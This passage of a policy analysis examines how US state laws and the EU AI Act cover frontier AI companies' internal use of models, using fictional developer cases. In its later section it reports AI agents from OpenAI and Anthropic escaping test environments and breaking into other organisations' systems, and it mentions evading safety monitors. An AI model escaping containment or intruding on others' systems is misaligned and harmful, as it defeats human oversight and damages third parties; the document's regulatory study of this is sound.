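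In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. The guide groups its indicators by the source of the threat and the factors that make harm possible. A company can generally limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. Indicators of insider threats, such as employees who might misuse a model, would go mainly to regulators in confidence. The same report would work for California, New York and the European Code of Practice.

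Requiring an argument is better than requiring a list of facts, because a reader can look for the weak step in an argument. But if a model improves gradually, the trigger has the same problem as the state laws. Plover's weekly updates may not count as substantial, so Larkfield might write one report in February and no more. The 90-day limit that Charnock and colleagues put on benchmark reporting would require new scores by 2 May. A good rule would require a full safety argument at the start and new measurements at fixed intervals.

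### The costs of disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist such reports. Details of where a model fits into the training process could reveal trade secrets, and even knowing that a new training run exists is useful to a competitor. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Disclosure could also spur rivals to develop AI faster.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing only broad summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. In a similar arrangement, Anthropic let David Rein, a METR employee, spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring internal agents. He found several new weaknesses, which the company could then fix before a model or an intruder exploited them.

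Confidential filing still requires companies to trust the government's security. A collection of reports on every leading company's internal models would be an obvious target for spies. California must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and New York must limit it to authorised staff. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle comparable secrets, but this requires secure facilities and people who understand the subject.

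A company that lets a model work for days without supervision might still face awkward questions from a regulator, even if no rival found out. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't remove this risk, but they argue that companies benefit from finding such problems early. The risk is also worth imposing on companies because asking such questions is much of the purpose of oversight.

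Confidential reporting also doesn't help forecasters. If companies report every useful figure only to a regulator, officials may learn that companies' internal models are far ahead of their released ones, while public estimates remain as uncertain as before. Both laws already require developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish and to keep the original text for five years. Legislators could go further and require companies to publish benchmark scores once they are a year old.

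### Filings and enforcement so far

Developers can now submit incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence through California's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page doesn't include any filings or the number received. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Because the filings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether every company has complied or the state has missed violations. New York can't enforce its law until January 2027.

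From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first report is due a year later. California's office does not have to include anything from the internal-use summaries. New York's office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets and security.

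## European Union law: duties tied to placing a model on the market

The European Union's AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, in which a company's duties usually begin when it puts a product on the market. Unlike California's and New York's laws, the Act does not mention internal use by name, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that its developer never puts on the market.

### The triggers in the text

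The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks competently. A system, such as a coding agent, is a model plus the software around it.

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial ...", even if it charges nothing. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the Union, either to someone else or "for own use". Article 2 covers providers that do either with a system, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place them on the market.

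| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Covered | Covered |
| Putting into service, including for own use | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Use by a person or company in the EU, or use of the output there | Covered | Not mentioned |

A company that gives its Dublin engineers an internal coding agent has fairly clearly put a system into service. This has little effect by itself, because most of the Act's duties for systems depend on the task, and writing software is not one of the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The important duties for a leading AI company concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. But the Act ties those duties to placing a model on the market and does not mention a provider's own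 use in that context.

Two exclusions narrow the Act's scope further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which loses its exemption once the system or model is in service.

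The Act doesn't define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, and using a powerful model to improve a company's training methods would be product-oriented.

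A company could cite the EU's data protection law, whose preamble supports a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. That would make it easier to call AI research scientific, but the company would still have to show that research was the model's only purpose. This would be hard to show for a general-purpose model that the company's legal department also uses to draft contracts.

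### What the recitals and guidelines add

Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 contains the best arguments both for and against covering internal models. The argument for coverage is that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. This would cover most internal use, because staff nearly always use a model through such a system.

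The same recital then exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The word "always" may remove the exemption for the most powerful models. Alternatively, the "relevant" obligations may be only those that already apply to a model on the market, in which case the sentence brings no new models under the Act. The first reading better fits the recital's stated reason, the harm such models could do, but it relies on a recital for something that Article 2 leaves out.

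The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that the Act can cover unreleased models. Pistillo points out that their examples of placing a model on the market include a model "used for internal processes". Given the recital, this probably means processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. The guidelines indicate how the Commission will enforce the Act, but the EU's courts will have the final say on its meaning.

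### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act's rules for models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

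Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework outlining how they manage systemic risk. They set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They assess each covered model throughout its life, including during development, and reassess it when they give it much more computing power or new tools. They may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The ability that makes internal use most valuable is automating AI research, and signatories have to consider it because the Code lists it as a source of systemic risk.

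The Model Report is much more detailed than the framework. It contains evaluation results, the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, and a description of how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Signatories must provide it when they place the model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, at any point in a covered model's life, including before release.

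| Duty | Can it apply before release? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Binding, though the Code's methods are voluntary |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Binding, though the Code's procedures are voluntary |
| Write a safety framework | Yes | Voluntary, under the Code |
| Submit a Model Report | No, it is due when the model is placed on the market | Voluntary, under the Code |

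If a company trains a model in January and sells it in Europe in June, its duty under the Act to assess the model's risks also covers the months before the sale. If the company never sells the model, the Act may not apply. A company may not know in January whether it will sell the model, so the safe course is to assume that the duty applies.

Kwon and Casper conclude that European officials would mainly see the general framework and any incident reports for a model that stays internal. Even if the Act covers the model, a company could describe its own offices as a low-risk setting and choose weaker precautions. The company also decides for itself whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety argument. Plover's weekly updates exposed the same weakness in the American state laws.

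### Three test cases

In this example, Larkfield, the fictional developer, now has engineers in Dublin as well as in the United States, and its models are powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

In the first case, Larkfield's staff use Plover for budgets, contracts and internal software, and nobody outside the company uses it. The argument for coverage is that Larkfield has built Plover into a system and put that system into service for its own use in Dublin. Under Recital 97, Plover then counts as placed on the market, and its systemic risk removes the exemption for internal processes. The argument against coverage is that Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and Larkfield has not done that in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Budgets and contracts also seem close to "purely internal processes".

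Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's own business use, which would erase most of the difference between the two triggers. He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would still cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models. Kwon and Casper also expect the Recital 97 route to cover most general-purpose models in everyday internal use. But Apollo Research concedes in a summary that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope, and the question could be decided either way.

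Larkfield could weaken the case for coverage by allowing only its American staff to use Plover. If it sent Plover's output to Dublin, the Act could still cover the system, because the rules for systems extend to output used in the EU. But the Act has no corresponding rule for models, so Larkfield might avoid the duties on models, which matter most.

In the second case, Plover writes and tests the training code for a new version of Tern, which Larkfield sells in Europe. The argument for coverage is stronger because Plover's work contributes to a product for customers. If that work is essential to the product, Larkfield can no longer rely on the exemption for internal processes. The work is also product-oriented, so the exclusion for scientific research shouldn't apply.

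Larkfield's best reply is that Plover was helpful but not essential, since Larkfield's engineers could have written the code themselves. It could also argue that everything it did before Tern's release was development, which Article 2(8) exempts. That argument is stronger for the work on Tern than for Plover, which was already in regular use. On balance, the Act should cover Plover, though no court has decided the point. Even if it doesn't, Tern's Model Report might reveal that Plover exists, because signatories have to outline how they plan to use other AI models to develop the reported one over the next six months.

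The third case is the easiest. Larkfield offers Tern under contract to five banks, one of them in Frankfurt, so it has supplied the model for use in the EU as part of its business. Under the Act, this counts as placing the model on the market whether or not Larkfield offers it to the public or charges for it. Restricted access can therefore trigger the full set of duties, including a signatory's Model Report.

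The strongest argument against coverage would be that the banks were only testing an unfinished model. That might work for a short trial with invented data, but not if the Frankfurt bank used Tern on its real programs, because the exclusion does not cover real-world testing. Larkfield would have a better defence if all five banks were American and used Tern only in the United States. Location would also decide whether a programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing fell under the Act.

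### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

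Once turnover passes €500 million, 3% of it exceeds €15 million and becomes the maximum fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far above the maximum in California or New York. Even a company with no revenue could face one of €15 million.

According to The Next Web, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Commission can't, and that a restriction might achieve little anyway if people could still reach the model online. A market restriction would do little about an internal model that is not for sale, so the powers to demand information and to evaluate the model are more useful in that case.

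Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now fine companies for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could matter more for internal models than for products that anyone can test.

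### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents are the first real test of the Act's scope. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included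 whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later, reported that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

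Scannell thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He told Euronews that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his remarks and quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

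The comparison is a good argument for a law about escapes, but it fits the text of the Act poorly. The Act's duties depend on a company supplying a model or system, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The rule on real-world testing does not clearly cover the case either, because the developers had intended to keep the tests contained, even though the agents reached real systems.

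The Commission has better arguments. It told MLex in September that internal use of a model "might constitute" placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. If internal use counts, the Commission could rely on how staff had used a model before or alongside the tests, and the escape would then be evidence of poor risk management.

The Commission could also concentrate on models that the companies later sold. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI released it the same month. If OpenAI placed Sol on the European market, its duty to assess and reduce Sol's risks would include the period before release. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's strongest case, but it would not cover the more capable prototype that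 also took part in the intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents one at a time is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the testing exclusion is as broad as some lawyers think. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, argues that the Act already applies once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Lagodinsky is right that companies need a clear answer. Developers need to know which rules apply before they run a test, but under the Commission's current position that depends partly on whether the test goes wrong.

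### Sale, training or internal use

Sale is an attractive legal trigger because it is easy to observe. It has a date and customers, and a regulator can buy the product. European officials also have long experience with product rules, and tying duties to sale lets researchers try out ideas without first filing reports.

However, a model can go on sale long after the danger begins, or never, as with OpenAI's prototype. Lagodinsky argues that the risk "materializes with technological availability", before the public can use a model. Requiring the most detailed report when a model goes on sale also gives companies a reason to keep their best models internal, where they have less to disclose.

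Duties triggered by training would apply earliest. Legislators can define the trigger by the amount of computing power used, as California does, and a company can predict when it will cross that threshold. But outsiders can't easily see a training run, and computing power is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, so some models that crossed the threshold would turn out to be harmless.

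Internal use is closer to the risk, because that is when a model may gain access to a company's code and computing clusters. But it is harder to define because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a model can move from experiment to everyday tool without any single moment of deployment. Researchers also have to use a model to find out whether it is safe, so a strict rule could delay the safety tests that regulators want.

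Stix and colleagues reviewed how other industries regulate research before sale, including the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. The rules commonly require organisations to assess risks, share safety information and limit which staff can handle the material. They show that such regulation is feasible, though an inspector can find a store of pathogens more easily than an extra copy of a model on a company's servers.

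Duties that grow in stages would be better than a single trigger. A company could send regulators a short notice before a very large training run, assess the risks before giving a model access to sensitive systems, and submit a full report before sale. Small research models would stay exempt. The Code of Practice already describes most of this work, so the EU would mainly need to clarify that its rules for models with systemic risk apply to internal use. Legislators could do that by adding "putting into service" to the part of Article 2 that covers general-purpose models. The Commission would still depend on developers and whistleblowers to learn when internal use had begun.
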